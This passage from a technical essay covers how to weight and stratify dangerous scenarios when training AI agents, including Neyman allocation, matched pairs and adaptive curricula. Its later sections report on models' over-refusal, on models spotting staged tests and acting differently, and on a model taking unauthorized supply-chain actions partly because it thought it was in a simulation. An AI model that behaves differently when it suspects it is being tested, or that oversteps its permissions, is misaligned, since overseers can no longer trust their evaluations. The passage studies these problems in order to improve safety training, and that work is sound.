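Here n is the number of examples, t is the number of training steps, γ\* is the widest possible margin and M is a limit on the size of the weights. The D_KL term measures how far the weights are from p\*, an ideal set that favors the examples closest to the boundary. The weights affect only the numerator, so they change how fast training converges but not where it ends up. But halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. If real training is anywhere near that slow, the effect of the weights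 could last longer than most training runs.

Xu and colleagues found that the weights do help determine the final solution when a model can't separate the data. Vo found the same in experiments on two interlocking crescents of points. A linear model can't separate the crescents, and its boundary still depended on the weights after 10,000 epochs. A small neural network did separate them, and its boundary ended up in the same place whatever the weights.

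Weights can also change the order in which a network learns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, it could tell the common digits apart by step 40 and the rare ones only at step 183. With weights that favored the rare digits, progress was balanced by step 70. Correcting for oversampling puts small weights on dangerous cases, so it should delay learning about them.

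The cause of the fading is still in dispute. Wang and colleagues blame the exponential tail of the cross-entropy loss. Replacing it with a loss that falls off more slowly restored the influence of the weights and improved test accuracy by as much as 9% over weighted cross-entropy. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that weights also stop mattering for very wide networks under squared loss, which has no exponential tail. (ERM, empirical risk minimization, is ordinary unweighted training.) Their result covers weights that change during training, as long as the weights settle at positive values. They add that regularization helps only if it is strong enough to make the model noticeably worse on its training data. The loss function therefore matters in classification, but it can't be the whole explanation.

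Between these extremes, weights may work but need to be a different size than usual. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) studies retraining only a network's last layer, where the model often can't fit every example. To equalize the error rates of a class with 20% of the data and one with 80%, the usual weight on the rare class is 4. With one parameter for every five examples, the paper's formula gives 7. Once the number of parameters per example exceeds twice the rare class's share of the data, no weight equalizes the error rates.

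### Weighting compared with resampling

Weighting an example and changing how often it appears are equivalent in theory but can behave differently in practice. An, Ying and Zhu (*Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, 2020) point out that both give the same average gradient, but weights can make individual gradients vary much more.

They illustrate this with a loss that has two low points. The better one suits a group that makes up 60% of the population but only 10% of the sample, so the group's weight is 6. Their stability condition simplifies to a limit on the learning rate, the size of each training step. With weights, training stays near a solution only if the learning rate is at most 2 divided by the weight, which is 0.33 for the better solution. With resampling, the limit is 2. At a learning rate of 0.5, weighted training left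 the better solution and settled in the worse one.

In the deletion example, the largest weight on the mix with 10% live data is 1.11, which lowers the limit only from 2 to 1.8. On a mix with 90% live data, the largest weight is 9.99 and the limit falls to 0.2. This is a toy problem, but it suggests that weights cause little instability when oversampling is moderate. Resampling back to the deployment distribution would undo the oversampling, so it is not an alternative.

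An and colleagues also compared the methods on real data, predicting which bank customers would sign up for a deposit. About eight customers refused for every one who accepted. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of customers, resampling scored 0.952, weighting 0.931 and using neither 0.928. They trained with Adam, a popular optimizer, for only five epochs, so weighting can help very little even before its effect has had much time to fade.

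Byrd and Lipton found that removing images of one class made the network favor the other class, and that importance weights did not undo this. Removing images changes which examples the network sees, whereas weighting or copying them does not. Oversampling dangerous situations could also change which examples an agent sees, if the additional episodes use new environments instead of repeating old ones.

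### Which premises hold for agents

The first premise is that the model can fit every example. For an agent, this corresponds to cases where the danger is visible, so the history determines the right action. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) analyzes training on outcome rewards under a version of this assumption adapted from classification to sequences of words. The assumption suits a mathematics problem, whose wording fixes the answer, but not a request to delete data when the agent has no evidence about who uses it. There, the same history leads to different rewards, so no policy gets every case right.

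The effect of weights in the ambiguous case can be calculated. Suppose an agent with no evidence asks with probability π. The average gradient on the log-odds of asking is

$$\pi(1-\pi)\sum_x q(x)\,w(x)\,\big[r(\text{ask},x)-r(\text{delete},x)\big]$$

where q is the training mix, w the weight and r the reward. The sum is −0.099 with importance weights and +9.9 without them. The first pushes the agent toward deleting and the second toward asking, and the sign stays the same however long training lasts. The weights should therefore keep working where they are needed. The puzzle experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues offer indirect support, because training frequencies shaped their models' choices in ambiguous cases, though they did not test weights.

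The second premise is that the set of examples is fixed. An agent generates new attempts throughout training, but possibly in the same environments. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on a single mathematics problem improved a language model's reasoning in several subjects, so training can reuse one task many times. If a hundred staged folders supply all the live data, a large network could learn to recognize the folders by name. Situations that the developer meant to be ambiguous would then be recognizably dangerous in training, and the weights could lose their effect.

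Byrd and Lipton's test with noisy labels shows how this might happen. They gave 5% of their training images the wrong label, so no general rule could fit them all. The network fitted them anyway, and the weights still had little effect. Noisy rewards therefore don't prevent the problem if the agent can memorize individual cases. Learning from a fixed log of past episodes carries a similar risk. *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2020) shows that when a large model learns a policy directly from such a log, the best fit can depend on which action the log happened to record. Collecting several new attempts at each task should reduce this risk.

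The third premise is that training is long. In the earlier count of 10,000 groups of attempts, 1,000 groups had live data. With a hundred environments, that is ten visits to each, far fewer than the hundreds of epochs over which the effect of importance weights faded in classifiers. The comparison is rough, because each visit includes eight attempts and the fading depends on how confident the model becomes. Reinforcement learning may also lead to a different kind of solution than classifier training does. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (2021) finds that, for simple linear policies, training tends toward the most random of the optimal policies.

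The optimizer also affects whether importance weights work. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so multiplying every gradient by 0.01 leaves the steps almost unchanged. The weights keep their effect when a batch mixes live and disposable cases, because Adam divides the combined gradient. But if the trainer ran thousands of consecutive updates on live data alone, Adam would gradually cancel the weight of 0.01. This follows from how Adam works, but neither Byrd and Lipton nor An and colleagues tested it.

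### When weights fail and when they do harm

If an agent has memorized its environments, the number of different environments may matter more than how often each one appears. Suppose a developer builds 100 live folders and 100 disposable ones, then draws live folders 10% of the time and applies the weights. Byrd and Lipton's results suggest that a network that has memorized all 200 could treat a new, ambiguous folder as if live data were about as common as disposable data, rather than 10% of cases as in training or 0.1% as in deployment. Nobody has shown this in an agent, but building many more disposable environments would be a sensible precaution.

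By the same reasoning, an uncorrected mix is less worrying when danger is visible. Extra copies of a case that the agent already handles correctly should have little effect on what it eventually learns, even in a network that shares parameters across situations. This is less certain in a short run, because the mix can still influence shared habits before the agent learns to tell the cases apart.

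Importance weights can even do harm in visibly dangerous situations when the trainer also penalizes the agent for moving away from its original policy. If the penalty has strength β, the best policy multiplies the original odds of asking by e^(wΔ/β), where w is the weight on the reward and Δ is how much more reward asking gets than deleting. Suppose an agent originally asks in 5% of cases where the data is visibly live, with β = 1 and Δ = 100.8. Without a weight, it learns to ask almost every time. With a weight of 0.01 on the reward alone, it asks in only about 13% of cases. Applying the same weight to the penalty fixes this. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2023), on learning from unbalanced logs, likewise hypothesizes that the objective and the penalty need the same weights, since otherwise the policy may exploit unfamiliar actions in low-weight states.

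A developer can test whether importance weights have any effect by training two copies of an agent on the same mix, one with them and one without, and comparing how often the two ask in new environments where the danger is ambiguous. If both ask equally often, the correction isn't working.

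## How to divide dangerous scenarios into strata and choose their shares

Oversampling and importance weights both work stratum by stratum, so a developer must decide how to group dangerous situations and how much of the training mix each group should get. To minimize noise, a stratum's share should be proportional to its deployment share times the spread of its rewards. In the deletion example, this comes to about 25% live data. Even with well-chosen shares, if staged dangers look different from ordinary work, an agent can learn to be careful only in scenes that look staged.

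### What makes a good set of strata

Importance weights can't correct for situations that are never sampled, so the strata together must cover every situation that could affect the reward. This usually requires a stratum for ordinary work as well as one for each kind of danger.

The strata also must not overlap. Suppose a developer gives 5% of training to tasks with live data and another 5% to tasks where the user never authorized a deletion. A task with both features can come from either stratum. If it is equally likely to come from each, a weight computed from one stratum alone is twice as large as it should be.

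The developer also needs to estimate how often each stratum occurs in deployment, because the importance weights depend on those frequencies. For a stratum such as deletions of live data, the developer can sample logged deletions and check whether anybody still depended on the data. This doesn't work for "situations where the agent is tempted to cut corners", because which situations qualify depends on the agent and changes as it learns.

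Within these limits, four properties of a danger are useful for dividing it up:

| Property | Deletion example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A scratch file or a company's payment records | One share cannot suit losses of very different sizes |
| Reversibility | Data with or without a backup | It changes how likely a mistake must be before asking is worthwhile |
| Authorization | A folder the user named or one the agent picked | The danger comes from the instruction and not from the data |
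| Visibility | A log that shows who reads the data, or no log | Ambiguous danger needs importance weights, and visible danger may not |

If a backup reduces the loss from a wrong deletion from 100 to 2, deleting is better than asking whenever the chance of live data is below 6.7%. Without a backup, that threshold is 0.198%. Authorization was the issue when GPT-5.6 deleted the wrong virtual machines. This list comes from reasoning about the example, not from experiments that compared ways of dividing dangerous scenarios.

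Finer strata leave fewer tasks in each one. Four properties with two values each make 16 strata, so a batch with 50 dangerous tasks would have about three in each. *Learning to Sample* (2019), a paper on estimating counts from database queries, requires each stratum to be above a minimum size and to contain enough trial samples to estimate its spread. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* trains on a benchmark of about 2,000 tasks covering 8 categories of risk and 10 kinds of agent failure. If every combination were a stratum, each would have about 25 tasks. Developers can merge strata that have similar stakes and call for the same response.

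### The shares with the least variance

Let p_h be stratum h's deployment share, q_h its training share and σ_h the standard deviation of the reward within it. The trainer runs n episodes, of which n·q_h come from stratum h, averages the reward in each stratum, and combines the averages using the deployment shares. The variance of the result is

$$\text{Var}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_h\frac{p_h^2\,\sigma_h^2}{q_h}$$

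The shares have to add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a small share of episodes from one stratum to another no longer helps, so the derivative p_h²σ_h²/q_h² must be the same for every stratum. This means that q_h is proportional to p_hσ_h:

$$q_h^*=\frac{p_h\,\sigma_h}{\sum_j p_j\,\sigma_j}$$

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, and *Optimum Allocation for Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling in R* (2021) traces it to a 1934 paper by Neyman. At these shares, the variance is (Σp_hσ_h)²/n. With proportional sampling, where each stratum keeps its deployment share, the variance is Σp_hσ_h²/n.

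Suppose the reward has a standard deviation of 0.3 among disposable-data tasks and 100 among live-data tasks, because some live data sets are worth far more than others. Then p_hσ_h is about 0.3 for disposable data and 0.1 for live data, so live data should make up 25% of the mix.

| Live data in training | Variance per episode | Improvement over proportional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (proportional) | 10.09 | 1 |
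| 1% | 1.09 | 9 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 50 |
| 25% | 0.16 | 63 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 50 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 11 |

The exact share matters little near the best value. Mixes with 10% and 50% live data are each only 25% noisier than the best mix. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) cites a textbook theorem that the advantage of the best shares over proportional sampling grows as the strata's spreads differ more. If every stratum had the same spread, proportional sampling would be best.

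The formula also shows why it helps to separate dangers by severity. Suppose nine in ten live data sets have a backup and deleting one is a loss of 10, while the tenth has none and deleting it is a loss of 910, so the average loss is still 100. Take an agent that deletes half the time in every kind of task, with the usual rewards of 1 and 0.8 for disposable data. If all live data is in one stratum, the formula gives it 66% of the mix. If it is split in two, data without a backup gets 30% and data with a backup gets 3%. The split reduces the variance to about a quarter of its previous value.

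Under Neyman allocation, a stratum's importance weight is proportional to 1/σ_h. GRPO already divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which has the same effect as the weights, so adding them would correct twice. This holds only if the spread within a group of attempts is the same as the spread across the stratum. In the earlier GRPO example, where the spreads were 50.4 and 0.1, Neyman allocation gives live data 33.5% of the mix. This is the same share at which GRPO learned the intended threshold of 1 in 505 without importance weights.

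### What the formula leaves out

The spread depends on what the agent currently does. If the agent deletes live data on every attempt and loses 100 each time, the spread is zero, and the formula gives that stratum no training. A developer therefore needs a minimum share for each dangerous stratum.

Beam's developers faced a similar problem when they trained the large language model to admit that it didn't know an answer. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a correct answer earned 1, an admission of ignorance 0.5 and a wrong answer 0. The developers sampled 16 responses to each candidate question and dropped questions on which every response earned the same reward. They sorted the rest into five bands by average reward and drew equally from each. This filter would have dropped any question that the model always got wrong, even if the model needed to learn to abstain on it. The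 developers therefore first trained the model on supervised examples, about two-thirds of them abstentions, so that reinforcement learning would have some abstentions to reward.

The formula also needs the spread within each stratum, which nobody knows in advance. A developer can estimate the spreads from a trial run, and *Adaptive optimal allocation in stratified sampling methods* (2007) recommends also using the trial samples in the final estimate. Calculated sample counts can also be fractions. Under proportional sampling, for example, a batch of 500 should contain half a live-data episode. *TS-Neyman* (2026), which applies the method to test sets for machine learning, gets whole numbers by adding samples one at a time, each to the stratum where it reduces the variance most. It shows that this gives the best possible allocation when the spreads are known.

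The best share also depends on cost. If live-data environments cost four times as much to run, the same derivation divides their term by the square root of 4, and the best share falls from 25% to 14%. An error in the deployment rate matters more. With the same spreads, the best share is 3% if live data makes up 0.01% of deployment tasks and 77% if it makes up 1%.

The formula gives the most precise estimate of the average reward, but that isn't always what helps an agent learn. For scenarios where the danger is visible, a developer may need a much larger share than the formula gives to get enough groups that contain both a good and a bad response.

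### Matched pairs

Whatever the shares, an agent may learn to recognize a danger by the wrong feature, such as the "prod" tag in the earlier example. Matched pairs are meant to prevent this. Each pair has a dangerous task and a safe one, with the same request, tools and folder names. The tasks differ only in the fact that creates the danger, such as whether a running service reads the data, so no other feature can help the agent tell them apart. *AgentBoundary* (2026) uses matched variants of the same workflow to test agents.

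Pairs can still mislead an agent if they look different from the rest of training. Suppose 10% of the mix is live data in staged folders, 10% is their safe twins, and 80% is ordinary tasks with a different look. Half the staged folders have live data, but importance weights reduce the live tasks to 0.1% of the total weight and raise the twins to 11.1%, so the agent learns that about 0.9% of staged-looking folders are live. This is above the threshold of 0.198%, so without other evidence the agent asks whenever a folder looks staged. It also never sees live data in an ordinary-looking folder, so it learns that deletion there is always safe. The developer can avoid this by building the ordinary tasks the same way as the pairs.

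### Hazards added to ordinary computer tasks

*Beyond Task Completion* starts from ordinary tasks to build its pairs. Its agent, SCOPE, operates a desktop computer using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Four language models in turn write a task, its starting files, a program that scores the result, and examples of correct and slightly wrong results. The task is accepted only if the program gives the untouched files a score near zero, the correct result full marks, and every wrong result less than full marks.

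The pipeline then adds a hazard to an accepted task without changing the user's goal or the scoring program. There are five kinds of hazard: deceptive pop-ups, on-screen text requesting an unauthorized action, imitation websites, stray login details, and malicious instructions hidden in notes. A detector checks for harm after every action, so an agent that triggers a hazard and then undoes the damage still fails. The reward for an attempt τ is

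$$r(\tau)=r_c(\tau)\times r_s(\tau)$$

Here r_c is a score from 0 to 1 for completing the task, and r_s is 1 if the agent avoided every hazard and 0 otherwise. Because the reward is the product of the two scores, the agent earns nothing unless it makes progress on the task safely. Adding the scores instead would let an agent earn half the available reward by doing nothing.

Giving up and causing harm both earn 0 under the product reward. If stopping were the only safe response, an agent trained on this reward would earn more on average by taking any risk that had some chance of success. SCOPE avoids this problem by adding hazards only to tasks that can be finished safely, and by teaching refusals separately.

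SCOPE used its hazard tasks for supervised training, not for reinforcement learning. The developers collected attempts at tasks and kept the ones that passed their filters as demonstrations. These included 2,199 attempts at ordinary tasks. Another 460, from 914 hazard tasks, were attempts where the agent noticed the hazard and still finished the job. The developers added 81 refusals of harmful requests or of tasks with no safe way to finish. Reinforcement learning then used 961 ordinary tasks, so the results don't show what an agent would learn from the product reward itself.

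The developers measured general skill on OSWorld, a set of 361 computer tasks, and safety on OS-BLIND, a set of 300 tasks in which a harmless instruction can lead to harm. The versions between the first and last rows had the same number of supervised training steps:

| Training | OSWorld tasks completed | OS-BLIND attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary tasks | 49.0% | 6.7% |
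| Ordinary and hazard tasks | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and extra refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| All three, then reinforcement learning | 54.2% | 64.3% |

The refusals made up only 3% of the demonstrations but produced most of the gain in safety. The hazard tasks added little to safety, but they seem to have helped the agent stay useful, since replacing them with more refusals reduced OSWorld performance by 6.5 percentage points. Differences of two or three points could be due to chance with this many tasks.

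OS-BLIND also counts an attack as avoided whether the agent continued safely, refused or failed at the task, so an over-cautious agent would score well. The gains on OSWorld suggest that SCOPE did not become over-cautious in general, but they don't rule out unnecessary refusals in situations that resemble attacks. The study also never compared matched hazards with unmatched ones, so it gives no evidence about whether the pairing helped.

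### The safety environment in Beam's training

In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the ratio of one harmless task to five harmful ones applies only to the safety environment, which made up a fixed 5% of the reinforcement learning for a "teacher" model trained for safety and alignment. Harmful tasks were therefore about 4.2% of that teacher's mix, if the other environments had none. A second teacher learned coding and other agent skills in a much larger run, and the developers then trained Beam to imitate both.

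The implicit weight on harm calculated earlier, a factor of 495 if 1% of real requests are harmful, therefore applies only within the safety environment. Over the teacher's whole mix, the factor is about 4.3. The factor of 495 is more relevant to requests that resemble those in the safety environment, such as a question about a toxic chemical with no stated purpose, while 4.3 is closer for requests that could have come from any environment.

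The environment includes harmless, gray-area and harmful tasks so that training discourages both needless refusals and harmful help. A language model judges each response. To pass, a response must answer a harmless request, and must refuse a harmful one or steer the conversation elsewhere. The rule has no third category, so each gray-area task is presumably labeled harmless or harmful. Beam's caution about unclear requests would then depend partly on how the developers labeled them.

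Compared with its supervised starting point, reinforcement learning raised the safety teacher's refusal rate on harmful requests by 8.3% and lowered its answer rate on harmless ones by 10.5%, as would be expected from a mix dominated by harmful tasks. Combining the teachers partly reversed this, lowering the refusal rate on harmful requests by 4.4% and raising the answer rate on harmless ones by 9.9%. The released model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones.

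The developers also compared safety teachers with 100 billion and 501 billion parameters, using the same data and training recipe. On an early version of their tests, the larger model refused harmless requests 48.7% less often but did 3.1% worse on harmful ones. The larger model may be better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, which would turn some ambiguous danger into visible danger. It could also be partly that the larger model is more likely to answer any request. Either way, a mix that makes a small model over-cautious may suit a larger one, so developers can't rely on small trial models to choose the shares.

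### Scenarios that look like tests

In the matched-pairs example, the agent could judge how dangerous a folder was by how staged it looked. Language models are good at spotting staged scenes. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 read complete records of its own behavior and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. It identified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each kind of traditional test in the study, and mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. It relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py".

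A model can recognize a test without mentioning it. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from such tests, far less often than it could identify them when asked. Beam's developers found that their model mentioned being tested about as often in most safety tests as on real users' prompts, but they caution that a model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognized it.

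A staged look can mislead an agent in the same way as the "prod" tag. If only staged-looking folders hold live data in training, the agent may learn to ask before deleting there and to delete without asking everywhere else. It would still look careful in every test that resembled its training. Importance weights can't correct this, so the developer has to change the scenarios themselves.

Studies of finished models show that signs of a test can change behavior, though not always in the same direction. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, including controlling simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's episodes were unsafe 24% of the time when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and 39% of the time otherwise. But *SayDo* does not find that suspicion systematically affects outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer to the test, decided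 that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and poured it.

Other models become less careful. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 openly available models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* and found that outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points when they presented harmful requests as hypothetical. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that the model's awareness of being in a simulation may have contributed to some of its unauthorized actions. A developer therefore can't predict whether an agent will behave more or less cautiously in training when a scenario looks staged.

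In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make scenarios more realistic in Petri, a tool in which one language model invents a scenario and plays the user and the tools for the model under test. In their method, a second copy of the tested model criticizes each step of the scenario and chooses the most realistic version. They then showed the tested model a staged record and a real one and asked which was more realistic. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the staged record 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it 10% of the time before the change and 26% after, and GPT-5.5 picked it 1% of the time before and 6% after.

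The extra realism also made the scenarios drift from their original instructions for all four models tested. In training, the same drift could make a dangerous task safe while leaving its "dangerous" label in place, so a developer would need to recheck the labels. The models' behavior changed too. Sonnet 4.6 refused in the original scenarios, where the harm was obvious, but often went along with harm that was part of routine work, even after identifying the problem in its reasoning. Practice on obvious hazards may therefore do little to prepare an agent for hazards in ordinary work.

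Starting from real work seems more promising. Williams and colleagues reconstructed coding sessions by OpenAI staff and had a language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A second model then compared the simulated and real endings of each session. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% when the simulator had none of this help. A developer could add hazards to sessions like these, as SCOPE does with its own tasks, although the hazards might still look planted.

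To find out what makes an agent suspect a test, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) takes tasks from AISI staff's real use of a coding agent and runs them in the testing software. If the agent still suspects a test, the software is the likely cause. If it doesn't, its suspicion in other tests more likely comes from their scenarios. In a training mix, it matters most whether a scene's appearance predicts danger. A developer can check this by removing the evidence that establishes whether the data is live, such as the list of who uses it, and training a classifier to predict the answer from what is left. If the classifier does better than a guess based only on the share of live data in the mix, the agent could learn the same shortcut.

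## Training mixes that follow the agent's current failures

An agent's weaknesses change as it trains, so shares that suit it at the start can be wrong a few hundred updates later. An *adaptive mix* changes its shares with the agent's current performance, usually by giving more episodes to the strata where the agent does badly. This can make better use of a fixed training budget. But when danger is ambiguous, it also changes how common danger appears to the agent, possibly in a direction the developer did not expect. The SAMPLR method avoids this by choosing scenarios adaptively while computing rewards as if hidden hazards occurred as often as in deployment.

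### Setting shares from failure rates

The simplest adaptive mix gives every stratum a minimum share, or *floor*, and divides the rest in proportion to recent failure rates. With H strata, a floor of m and a failure rate of f_h in stratum h, the next round's share is

$$q_h = m + (1 - Hm)\,\frac{f_h}{\sum_j f_j}$$

Suppose a developer sorts deletion tasks into three strata. In one, the data is disposable. In another, the data is live and the access log names a service that reads it. In the last, the data is live but only a settings file mentions the service. The agent can open both files, so the danger is visible in all three. A failure means deleting live data or asking about disposable data. With a floor of 10% and invented failure rates, three rounds go like this:

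| | Disposable | Live, reader in the log | Live, reader in the settings file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 share | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Round 1 failure rate | 5% | 40% | 80% |
| Round 2 share | 12.8% | 32.4% | 54.8% |
| Round 2 failure rate | 5% | 10% | 60% |
| Round 3 share | 14.7% | 19.3% | 66.0% |
| Round 3 failure rate | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Round 4 share | 27.5% | 27.5% | 45.0% |

After round 1, the settings-file stratum accounts for 80 of the 125 percentage points of failure, so it gets 64% of the adjustable 70%, plus its floor. By round 3, the agent has learned to check the settings file but has started asking about some disposable data, so the disposable-data stratum's share goes up.

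Importance weights still work here if the trainer computes them each round from that round's shares. In round 2, the weight for disposable data is 0.999/0.128, about 7.8, and the effective sample size is about 13% of the batch. The floor keeps every weight at 10 or below.

*DeliveryGym* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a mix of this kind to train Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that handles images and text, as a courier in a simulated city. After every 200 training episodes, the trainer ran fixed test scenarios for obeying traffic lights, getting around blocked streets, and planning several orders at once, and updated a smoothed failure rate for each skill. Then 70% of training targeted the skills according to those rates, and 30% came from the original distribution.

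After 100 updates, the agent earned 18% more per shift than one trained on a uniform mix, 10% more than one whose targets stayed fixed at the initial weaknesses, and 14% more than one with randomly chosen targets. The last two comparisons are the most informative because the agents with updated, fixed and random targets all had the same amount of targeted practice. By these figures, the agent with fixed targets earned about 7% more than the one trained on the uniform mix, so a developer can get part of the benefit from a single diagnosis at the start.

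### Failure rate, regret and learning progress

The shares can also depend on signals other than failure rate, such as regret or learning progress. *Regret* is the gap between the best reward achievable in a scenario and the reward the agent gets there. *Learning progress* is how fast the agent's performance is changing. *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of walking robots, measures it as the change in average reward between two consecutive evaluations.

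These signals can disagree. Between rounds 1 and 2 in the table, the failure rate fell by 30 points in the log stratum and by 20 points in the settings-file stratum. A mix based on learning progress would therefore sample the log stratum more, although the agent still fails six times as often on the settings file. Failure rate also doesn't reflect the stakes, since a destroyed data set and an unnecessary question each count as one failure, even though their regrets are 100.8 and 0.2.

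The signals differ most on tasks where the agent never succeeds:

| Agent's current skill | Failure rate | Regret | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Improving | moderate | moderate | high |
| Always fails, but success is possible | 100% | high | 0 |
| Always fails, and success is impossible | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a bug leaves some environments without permission to delete and without a working way to ask, so every attempt earns 0. If these tasks form a fourth stratum and the failure rate in the other three falls to 2%, the formula gives the broken stratum 10% + 60% × 1/1.06, or about 67% of the mix. The agent learns nothing from these tasks, and their share grows as it improves elsewhere. Kang and colleagues avoid this by filtering out infeasible tasks, but that works only if the developer can recognize them. Using regret instead of failure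 rate would in principle require no filter, because regret is zero when no agent could do better.

Sampling by learning progress also avoids broken tasks, but it misses hazards that the agent has not yet begun to handle. Methods that favor tasks with mixed outcomes can miss them too. *AceGRPO* (2026), a method for agents that do machine-learning engineering, favors starting points where some attempts succeed and others fail, since GRPO learns nothing when every attempt in a group earns the same reward. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) includes a baseline that prioritizes tasks with success rates between 10% and 90%. In the earlier example, the untrained agent asks about visibly live data in 5% of attempts, so those tasks would fall below the 10% limit, even though about a third of the groups with live data are useful for learning.

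### Prioritized Level Replay

Measuring regret exactly requires knowing the best achievable reward, which developers rarely do. A common substitute is to measure how badly the trainer predicted the agent's reward. *Prioritized Level Replay* (PLR; Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduced this approach for games that generate their own levels. A *level* is one specific scenario, so PLR adjusts the mix scenario by scenario instead of stratum by stratum.

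Many reinforcement-learning algorithms train a second network, the *critic* V, to predict future reward. After the agent plays a level for T steps, PLR gives the level the score

$$S=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\Big|\sum_{k\ge t}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k\Big|,\qquad \delta_k=r_k+\gamma V(s_{k+1})-V(s_k)$$

Here s_k is the state at step k, r_k is the reward, and δ_k is the critic's error at that step. The numbers γ and λ, both between 0 and 1, reduce the influence of later steps. A high score means the agent did much better or worse than the critic predicted, which suggests there is still something to learn.

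PLR then ranks the levels by score and replays each with probability

$$P=(1-\rho)\,\frac{\text{rank}^{-1/\beta}}{\sum \text{rank}^{-1/\beta}}+\rho\,\frac{\text{episodes since last replay}}{\sum \text{episodes since last replay}}$$

Old scores become unreliable as the agent changes, so the second term favors levels it has not played recently. With β and ρ both set to 0.1, as in the main experiments, the formula gives the top-ranked level about 90% of replays until its score drops.

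Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel tested PLR on Procgen, a set of 16 video games, by training on 200 levels of each game and testing on new ones. Over 10 runs, PLR scored 28% higher than uniform sampling on average. Another method, based on the slope of recent rewards (a form of learning progress), scored only 3% higher and did significantly worse than uniform sampling on one game. PLR improved on uniform sampling only when it used both the level scores and the time since each level was last replayed.

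Scoring levels by the critic's error works well for unsolvable levels, because the critic soon learns to predict failure and the score falls. But the score also falls to about zero when an agent deletes visibly live data every time, because the critic learns to predict the loss of 100. The true regret is still 100.8. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel expect agents to learn skills on easier levels that later make the hard ones useful. That may be reasonable for video games, but a developer who cares about one specific hazard shouldn't depend on it.

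*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) adds a theoretical guarantee by treating training as a game between the agent and a teacher that picks levels with high regret. In the modified method, robust PLR, the trainer plays new levels only to score them and updates the agent only on replayed levels. Once neither the agent nor the teacher can gain by changing its strategy, the agent's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret.

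### What regret does to ambiguous danger

That guarantee makes the agent over-cautious in the deletion example when it has no evidence about the data. If the agent deletes with probability d, its regret is 100.8d on live data and 0.2(1 − d) on disposable data. The larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, at d = 0.2/101, or about 0.2%. The agent therefore asks in 99.8% of such tasks, although deleting is better at deployment frequencies.

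Before training reaches that point, the shares may swing back and forth. If the agent always deletes, all the regret is on live data, so the teacher picks live data until the agent learns to ask. All the regret is then on disposable data, so the teacher switches back.

The reward determines whether failure rates cause the same swings. Suppose there are two strata, each with a floor of 10%, and the agent always deletes. The next round has 90% live data, and the agent learns to ask. The live share then drops to 10%, still far above the 0.198% threshold for asking, so the agent keeps asking and the mix stays there. Under GRPO, which counts both mistakes equally, the threshold is 50%, so the agent could alternate between asking and deleting every round.

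Importance weights stop the swings, but the mix still wastes samples. With correct weights, the agent settles on deleting, which is the right choice given what it knows, but it still "fails" when ambiguous data turns out to be live. The formula would therefore keep live data at 90% of the mix indefinitely, which reduces the effective sample size to 10%. To avoid this, the trainer has to judge the agent by what it could have known.

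### How SAMPLR works

SAMPLR does this by changing the rewards. Jiang and colleagues, who introduced the icy-road example, built it on robust PLR. For each episode:

1. With some fixed probability, the trainer draws a new scenario at deployment frequencies, runs the agent in it and scores its regret, but does not learn from it.
2. Otherwise, the trainer replays a stored scenario with high regret, in which hidden hazards may be far more common than in deployment.
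3. At each step of a replayed scenario, the agent chooses an action based on what it has really seen.
4. A *belief model* works out how likely each hidden hazard is, given that history and the deployment frequencies, and draws one possibility at random.
5. The trainer copies the current state into a second simulator, replaces the hidden hazards with the drawn ones, and carries out the agent's action there.
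6. The reward and next state from the second simulator go into the learning update and the regret score. The real episode continues with its original hazards.

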